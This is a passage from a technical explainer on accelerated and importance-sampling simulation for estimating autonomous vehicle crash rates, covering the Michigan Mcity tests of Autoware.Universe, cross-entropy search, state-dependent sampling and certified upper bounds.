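$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{Np}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{Np}}.$$

Since $Np$ is the expected number of crashes, a 10% relative standard error requires about 100 crashes. At 3 crashes per million runs, that takes about 33 million runs. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) gives the rule that a relative error of $\epsilon$ takes about $1/(p\epsilon^2)$ runs. A policy that is ten times safer therefore takes ten times as many runs to evaluate to the same relative error.

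Liu and colleagues at the University of Michigan ran a simulated city test about 3,500 times on several cloud computers. This took 936 hours, or 16 minutes per run. At that pace, 33 million runs would take about a thousand years. More computers would shorten this, but the developers would have to repeat all the runs for every release.

### Making dangerous behavior common

In the earlier sections, importance weights corrected for a difference between the logged driver's actions and the new policy's. Here the new policy drives in every run, and the weights correct for a difference in the traffic. Let $P(u_t \mid s_t)$ be the natural probability that the other road users take actions $u_t$ in state $s_t$, and $q(u_t \mid s_t)$ the probability in the test. The weight of a run is

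$$w = \prod_{t} \frac{P(u_t \mid s_t)}{q(u_t \mid s_t)},$$

and the crash rate is the average of $w$ over all runs, with a zero for each run that has no crash. The car's own action probabilities cancel, so the testers don't need to know how the software works. They also know $P$ and $q$ exactly, because they wrote both into the simulator.

Suppose the policy crashes only when another car cuts in sharply, which happens in one of 10,000 natural runs. The testers make it happen in one of ten, so each run with a cut-in has a weight of 0.0001 / 0.1 = 0.001. If 10,000 runs produce 1,000 cut-ins and 200 crashes, the estimated crash rate is

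$$\frac{200 \times 0.001}{10{,}000} = 0.00002,$$

or 2 in 100,000 runs. Every crash has the same weight here, so the relative standard error depends only on the number of crashes and is $\sqrt{0.98/200}$, or 7%. Plain simulation would need about 10 million runs for the same precision, a thousand times as many. In a real test the weights differ from crash to crash, which makes the estimate less precise for a given number of crashes.

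The coverage condition now applies to the traffic: every natural behavior that could lead to a crash must remain possible in the test.

### A natural traffic model with human errors

The Michigan group developed its method on highways before applying it to a city. In *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021) started from 186 million data points recorded in two studies of everyday driving. Each simulated driver could change lanes to either side or choose one of 31 levels of acceleration or braking. They counted how often real drivers took each action in each kind of situation, and had the simulated drivers choose an action once a second with the same frequencies. The resulting distributions of speed and following distance closely matched the recorded ones, while those produced by standard traffic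 formulas calibrated on other data were visibly unnatural.

For the city, Liu and colleagues still use standard formulas for following and changing lanes. Those formulas describe drivers who never crash, so the researchers add mistakes. At each moment, every simulated driver has a small chance of ignoring one of the six nearest vehicles for a while, which can cause a careless cut-in or a failure to yield at a roundabout. Drivers can also overlook a signal and run a red light.

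They then adjust the chances of these mistakes until the simulated human drivers crash about as often as real ones. Let $A_{k,i}$ be the rate of crash type $k$ that mistake $i$ currently causes, and $I_i$ the factor by which to multiply that mistake's probability. The predicted rate of each crash type is

$$\hat R_k = \sum_i A_{k,i} I_i.$$

A program chooses the factors, each between 0.5 and 2, that bring the predicted crash rates closest to the recorded ones. If missed red lights caused all side-impact crashes, and the simulated rate of those crashes was 0.8 per million miles but the recorded rate was 1.2, the program would multiply the chance of missing a red light by 1.5. Crash rates change in proportion to these probabilities only when the changes are small, so the researchers simulate again and repeat the adjustment.

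The simulated human drivers had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records for 2016 to 2021. The mix of crash types and locations was also close to Ann Arbor's. However, the researchers used the same state crash database to set the probabilities, so this agreement confirms only that the fitting worked. A real test of the model would be to predict crashes in a city it was not fitted to.

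### Choosing the critical vehicle

Changing every driver's behavior at once would make the weights vary too much to be useful. Feng and colleagues therefore change one vehicle's behavior at a time, and only when that vehicle could cause a crash. Most serious crashes involve few vehicles. In the United States in 2018, 91.5% of fatal injuries happened in crashes involving one or two vehicles.

For each nearby vehicle, the program multiplies the natural probability of each possible maneuver by the chance that the maneuver would lead to a crash with the car under test:

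$$V(u \mid s) = P(u \mid s) \, P(\text{crash} \mid s, u).$$

A vehicle's criticality $C(s)$ is the sum of $V$ over its maneuvers, and the program alters the vehicle with the highest criticality. Because the tested software is a black box, the program estimates the chance of a crash using a stand-in driver. On the highway, the stand-in was a standard model of human driving.

The critical vehicle then chooses its maneuver from a mixture of natural and dangerous behavior,

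$$q(u \mid s) = \varepsilon P(u \mid s) + (1-\varepsilon)\frac{V(u \mid s)}{C(s)},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the share of natural behavior. All other vehicles behave naturally. Suppose a car in the next lane would naturally cut in with probability 0.001, and only a cut-in could cause a crash. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, it cuts in with probability 0.5005 and stays in its lane with probability 0.4995. The weights are about 0.002 for cutting in and 2 for staying.

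The mixture made the highway tests far faster. Feng and colleagues evaluated two driving policies in 400-meter runs and stopped when the half-width of the confidence interval fell to 30% of the estimate.

| Policy | Miles per crash | Plain runs | Accelerated runs | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Based on standard driving models | 513,000 | 43.9 million | 87,400 | About 500 times |
| Trained by reinforcement learning | 1.54 million | 141 million | 23,200 | About 6,000 times |

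The program altered under 2% of the nearby vehicles' maneuvers. For the second policy, nearly 5% of accelerated runs ended in a crash. After weighting, the rate of each of five crash types matched plain simulation to within the intended precision. This is the strongest evidence for the method, because the researchers also ran the plain simulations needed to check it.

The run counts are less certain. In ten repeated tests of the second policy at each of three values of $\varepsilon$, reaching the same precision took only 2,270 to 9,400 runs on average, against 23,200 in the main comparison. Some tests may have stopped early because they had not yet produced a crash with a large weight, which makes the interval too narrow. Fixing the run count in advance would avoid this.

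### The misprinted sampling formula

The 2026 paper by Liu and colleagues prints the sampling formula without its first term:

$$q(u \mid s) = \varepsilon\,\frac{V(u \mid s)}{C(s)}, \qquad \varepsilon = 3000.$$

The values of $V/C$ add up to 1, so these "probabilities" add up to 3,000. The estimate also needs the missing term to be valid, because without it the critical vehicle would never try a maneuver that the stand-in driver was certain to survive, and the test would miss any crash that only the real software would have.

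The paper cites the original method for the value of 3,000, but $\varepsilon$ in that method is a share, and Feng and colleagues tried 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. A May 2025 preprint by Liu and colleagues explains the number. The program multiplies the natural probability of each predicted collision by 3,000, then caps the result at 0.1 for collisions at intersections and 0.01 for others. A collision with a natural probability of one in 100,000 would get a probability of 3% at an intersection and 1% elsewhere, with weights of 1/3,000 and 1/1,000. This is a valid distribution if natural behavior gets the remaining probability.

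The caps probably also keep the weights from growing too large. In the highway example, each time a driver stays in lane, the weight of the run doubles, so ten such moments multiply it by 1,024. This hardly matters in a 400-meter run, which had one or two altered maneuvers on average, but it would make the estimate for a long city lap useless. With the caps, ten moments multiply the weight by at most 2.9 at intersections and 1.1 elsewhere. Anyone repeating the test should follow the preprint and its released code instead of the printed formula.

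### The test of Autoware.Universe

Liu and colleagues tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in a simulation of Mcity, the University of Michigan's test track. Each run was one lap of a course with signalized intersections, an unprotected left turn and roundabouts. The system had an estimated 0.00301 crashes per mile (one every 332 miles), about 1,000 times the human rate of 0.000003 (one every 333,000 miles).

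The researchers plot how the estimate converges but give no confidence interval in the text. Acceleration was also less necessary here than it would be for a good policy. At 0.003 crashes per mile, plain simulation would give a 10% standard error after about 33,000 miles and a 30% standard error after under 4,000. The test therefore shows that the method works on a large city course, but not that it can measure the crash rate there of a policy about as safe as a human driver.

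Several choices affect the figure of 0.00301:

- The researchers gave the software the true positions of all road users, so the rate leaves out crashes caused by perception errors.
- According to the preprint, they excluded laps in which the simulator or the software behaved abnormally, for example when the car got stuck. A car stuck in a roundabout may well get hit.
- The simulation counts impacts at under 5 mph, many of which would never reach a human driver's crash record.

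The first two choices favor the software and the third counts against it. None could plausibly explain a factor of 1,000, but they could decide the result for a policy close to the human rate.

A separate test of 14 basic competencies used fixed situations instead of random traffic. The researchers ran each case three times and failed the system if any run ended in a collision. Autoware.Universe passed 6 of the 14. It hit pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk in 79% of runs, and crashed in 7 of 273 unprotected left turns. The researchers chose the cases to cover a range of difficulty and ignored how often each would occur, so these figures are not crash rates.

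The preprint also reported 6 passes, but not the same 6:

| Competency | 2025 preprint | 2026 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Responding to a cut-in | Failed 14 of 46 cases | Passed all 36 cases |
| Responding to a car drifting over from a lane in the same direction | Failed 7 of 46 cases | Passed all 36 cases |
| Unprotected left turn | Passed all 53 cases | Crashed in 7 of 273 runs |
| Merging into a roundabout | Passed all 40 cases | Crashed in 8 of 120 runs |

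The crash rate, number of laps and computing time are identical in the two versions, so the researchers evidently did not repeat the random-traffic test. The choice of cases may explain the changes in the competency results. The researchers generated enough cases to certify each competency with 95% confidence, but that figure depends on the assumption that a car that passes one case will very probably pass similar ones. This assumption is hard to trust because four of the 14 results reversed between versions.

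The random traffic was more useful for finding faults. In one roundabout, the software got stuck while replanning its path, but only if another car had edged in at a particular position. The researchers reported the fault and the developers fixed it. The software also did not yield to aggressive drivers when it had the right of way, which caused several crashes. In another case, it stopped in the middle of an intersection for a car facing a red light.

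The researchers also ran the tests on a physical track. A Tesla with Full Self-Driving 12.5.5 passed all ten cases, five with a dummy vehicle turning left across its path and five with a dummy child. Even if those cases had been a random sample, ten passes would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%. The researchers also drove a Lincoln running Autoware.Universe on the empty track among virtual traffic, where it had crashes similar to those in the simulation. These demonstrations show that the tests are practical with real cars, but the demonstrations are too small to check the simulated crash rate.

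### Searching for dangerous traffic automatically

The Michigan method needs a stand-in driver to predict which maneuvers are dangerous. O'Kelly and colleagues instead let the program learn this from the tested policy's own runs, using the *cross-entropy method*:

1. Simulate a batch of runs with natural traffic.
2. Find the most dangerous 1%, measured by the shortest time to collision.
3. Shift the traffic's probabilities toward the conditions in those runs, using weights to account for how likely they are naturally.
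4. Repeat with the new probabilities, then draw a final sample and weight it back to natural traffic.

Ranking runs by danger lets the search improve before it has found any crash. The test used a 2 km stretch of highway in California with five other vehicles trained to imitate recorded drivers. The search could change these vehicles' starting positions, speeds and headings, as well as 404 numbers in the network that controlled them. It shifted toward runs in which the other vehicles boxed in the tested car and those behind it were 20% faster.

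The final samples contained 2 to 20 times as many dangerous runs as natural traffic did. For the rarest event, a time to collision below 0.14 seconds, the results for one policy were as follows:

| Method | Final runs | Estimate per million runs | Relative standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain simulation | 1.3 million | 12.4 ± 3.1 | 25% |
| Adaptive search | 100,000 | 19.8 ± 8.9 | 45% |
| Plain simulation | 100,000 | 20.0 ± 14.1 | 71% |

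The comparison at 100,000 runs excludes the search, which took another 500,000 runs (100 rounds of 5,000). If developers used all 600,000 runs for plain simulation, the relative standard error would be about 37% or less, better than the adaptive result. The search becomes worthwhile when the event is rarer or when many more runs follow the search. For a second policy, which drove from camera images, the researchers used a search of only 20,000 runs, and in that case the two methods perform about equally well.

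### Dangerous behavior that depends on the situation

A sampler that sets the traffic's tendencies once per run can't easily produce a pedestrian who hesitates and then steps out just as the car arrives. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) uses sampling probabilities that depend on the current state. At each moment, a neural network uses the state to set the mean and spread of the next disturbance, such as a change in the pedestrian's acceleration.

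The program trains the network on a collection of dangerous runs. It proposes new runs and keeps each one with a probability that depends on how natural and how close to failure it is compared with the run it would replace. Near misses count as partial failures, because otherwise almost every early proposal would be useless. The network gradually learns to produce runs like those in the collection, and the program estimates the failure rate from all the proposed runs, suitably weighted.

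One of the four test problems was a car approaching a pedestrian at a crosswalk. The program controlled the pedestrian's movement and the errors in the car's perception of the pedestrian's position and speed. The researchers first estimated the failure rate at 59 per million from ten million plain runs. They then gave each method 50,000 runs and repeated the test ten times.

| Method | Average error, crosswalk | Average error, aircraft avoidance |
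|---|---|---|
| Plain simulation | 28% | 54% |
| Cross-entropy method | 22% | 26% |
| Reinforcement learning | 41% | 91% |
| State-dependent sampling | 9% | 18% |

State-dependent sampling was also the most accurate on the other two problems, an inverted pendulum and an F-16 ground collision avoidance system. The crosswalk result is encouraging because the run had 100 steps, and many weighted methods fail at that length. But the car followed a simple rule and faced only one pedestrian. City traffic with dozens of road users would be a much harder test, and few developers could run enough plain simulation to check the estimate for a policy that rarely fails.

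### Failures that the sampler never reaches

The most serious danger in accelerated simulation is that the sampler finds one type of failure and misses another. The estimate is then too low, and the standard error doesn't show this because it reflects only the failures in the sample.

In the pendulum test by Delecki and colleagues, the pendulum could fall to the left or the right, but the cross-entropy method learned to push it only one way. Its estimates of the failure rate were on average 54% too low. They varied by only about 5 percentage points between the ten repeats, so a developer who repeated the test to check its reliability could have missed the error.

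The highway tests by O'Kelly and colleagues show signs of the same problem. For the camera-based policy, the adaptive estimates were lower than those from plain simulation at all four danger thresholds. At one threshold, adaptive search gave 190 ± 31 events per million runs and plain simulation gave 432 ± 90, a gap of about 2.5 standard errors. The four comparisons share the same runs, so this could be chance, but we would expect the same pattern if the search had missed some of the dangerous traffic.

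*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2021) proves that such an underestimate can go undetected. In a version of its example, a policy crashes if an oncoming driver's speed is more than four standard deviations above or below the average. If speeds follow a bell curve, each kind of crash has a probability of 3.2 in 100,000, for a total of 6.3 in 100,000. Suppose the sampler has found only the fast drivers and centers its samples on their speeds. After 10,000 runs, the estimate will be close to 3.2 in 100,000 with a standard error of about 2%, although the true rate is twice as high. The formula is still right on average, because an extremely slow driver would have an enormous weight, but the sampler will practically never draw one.

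Mixing in natural behavior is of limited help because a test can still miss crashes that happen without a cut-in. In the cut-in example, 9,000 of the 10,000 runs were ordinary runs, with no cut-in, and each has a weight of 1.11. If the policy also crashes in one of 100,000 ordinary runs, its true crash rate is about 3 in 100,000. Yet 91% of such tests would contain no ordinary crash and would give an estimate near 2 in 100,000, with the same 7% standard error. In most of the others, a single ordinary crash would raise the estimate to about 13 in 100,000.

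Without the assumption that crashes require a cut-in, the 9,000 ordinary runs show only that the rate of other crashes is below about 33 in 100,000 runs, by the rule of three. This bound is far above the accelerated estimate. A developer should report both, because the gap shows how much of the estimate's apparent precision depends on knowing which situations lead to crashes.

Developers can reduce the danger by combining the results of several searches that start from different places. They can also compare accelerated and plain simulation on an event common enough for plain simulation to measure, such as a near-crash. Agreement between the two is reassuring, but both checks would miss a failure that no near-crashes precede.

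### Certified upper bounds

Arief and colleagues address this problem by estimating an upper bound on the failure rate instead of the rate itself. Their method, Deep-PrAE, treats every situation as a failure unless the data show that it is safe.

Suppose two numbers describe a cut-in: how short the gap is and how fast the car is closing it. The method assumes that making either number more dangerous can never turn a crash into a safe outcome. If the policy survives a cut-in at 15 meters with a closing speed of 5 meters per second, it must then also survive any cut-in with a longer gap and a lower closing speed. The procedure has four steps:

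1. Run any search method and record which situations ended in failure.
2. Train a neural network to separate failures from safe situations, and enlarge its failure region until everything outside it is provably safe under the assumption.
3. Find the most likely situation in each part of that region, which the researchers call a *dominating point*.
4. Sample around all of these points together, and estimate the natural probability of the whole region.

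The example with fast and slow drivers has two dominating points, one at each end of the speed range. A sampler that covers both gives the right answer. The network in step 2 may be inaccurate, but its errors can only enlarge the failure region. If the true crash rate is 2 in 100,000 and the enlarged region has a probability of 5 in 100,000, the estimate will be about 5 in 100,000. More data from step 1 would shrink the region and tighten this upper bound.

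The certificate limits the chance that the estimate falls below the true failure rate by more than a chosen margin, such as a 5% chance of falling more than 10% below it. As failures get rarer, the required number of runs grows much more slowly than in plain simulation. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) develops the theory for a broad class of distributions without heavy tails.

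The method's weak point for driving is its assumption that danger increases steadily. The fault in the Autoware.Universe roundabout appeared only when the other car was in one position, so a closer car could have been harmless. In another roundabout test by Liu and colleagues, the software crashed in all six runs of two cases rated low risk, because it pulled out ahead of the other car and then braked. A certificate based on this assumption would be wrong for such a policy. The method is more convincing for a narrow question, such as whether emergency braking works at a given gap and speed, than for a whole drive through a city.

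### Errors in the traffic model

The weights convert the test traffic back to the simulator's natural traffic, which may differ from traffic on the road. If sharp cut-ins happen on the road three times in 10,000 runs instead of once, the crash rate in the first example is 6 in 100,000, not 2. The 7% standard error doesn't include this error, which more runs won't reduce. O'Kelly and colleagues accept that the estimated probability is meaningful only if the traffic model is accurate, but point out that the search can still find dangerous situations when the model is inaccurate.

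Calibrating the simulator to human crash records fixes only part of the problem, because different models can produce the same human crash rate. One model might have 30 dangerous cut-ins per million miles, with the human being cut off crashing in one of 10. Another might have 300 cut-ins, with a crash in one of 100. Both give 3 human crashes per million miles. A policy that crashes in one of 20 such cut-ins would have 1.5 crashes per million miles in the first model and 15 in the second, which is either half the human rate or five times it. To tell the models apart, developers need data on how often the cut-ins happen as well as how often they end in a crash.

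Real drivers may also treat an automated car differently, for example by cutting in more often once they learn that it always brakes. A company with automated cars already on the road can measure this effect, which is absent from records of human drivers.

Developers can examine many of these errors without running the simulation again. A different traffic model changes the natural probabilities $P$, but the runs and their test probabilities $q$ stay the same, so developers only need to recompute the weights. In the cut-in example, changing the natural frequency to three in 10,000 raises each weight to 0.003, and the same 200 crashes then give the new rate of 6 in 100,000. Developers can repeat this for every traffic model that fits their data and use the highest rate in the release decision. This works only for behavior that the test traffic already included often enough. Developers need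 new runs for a new kind of behavior or a change in how drivers' mistakes affect the rest of the traffic. If the policy has already driven on the road, they can also use paired road and simulated drives to correct the simulator, although a few hundred pairs will provide little evidence about crashes this rare.
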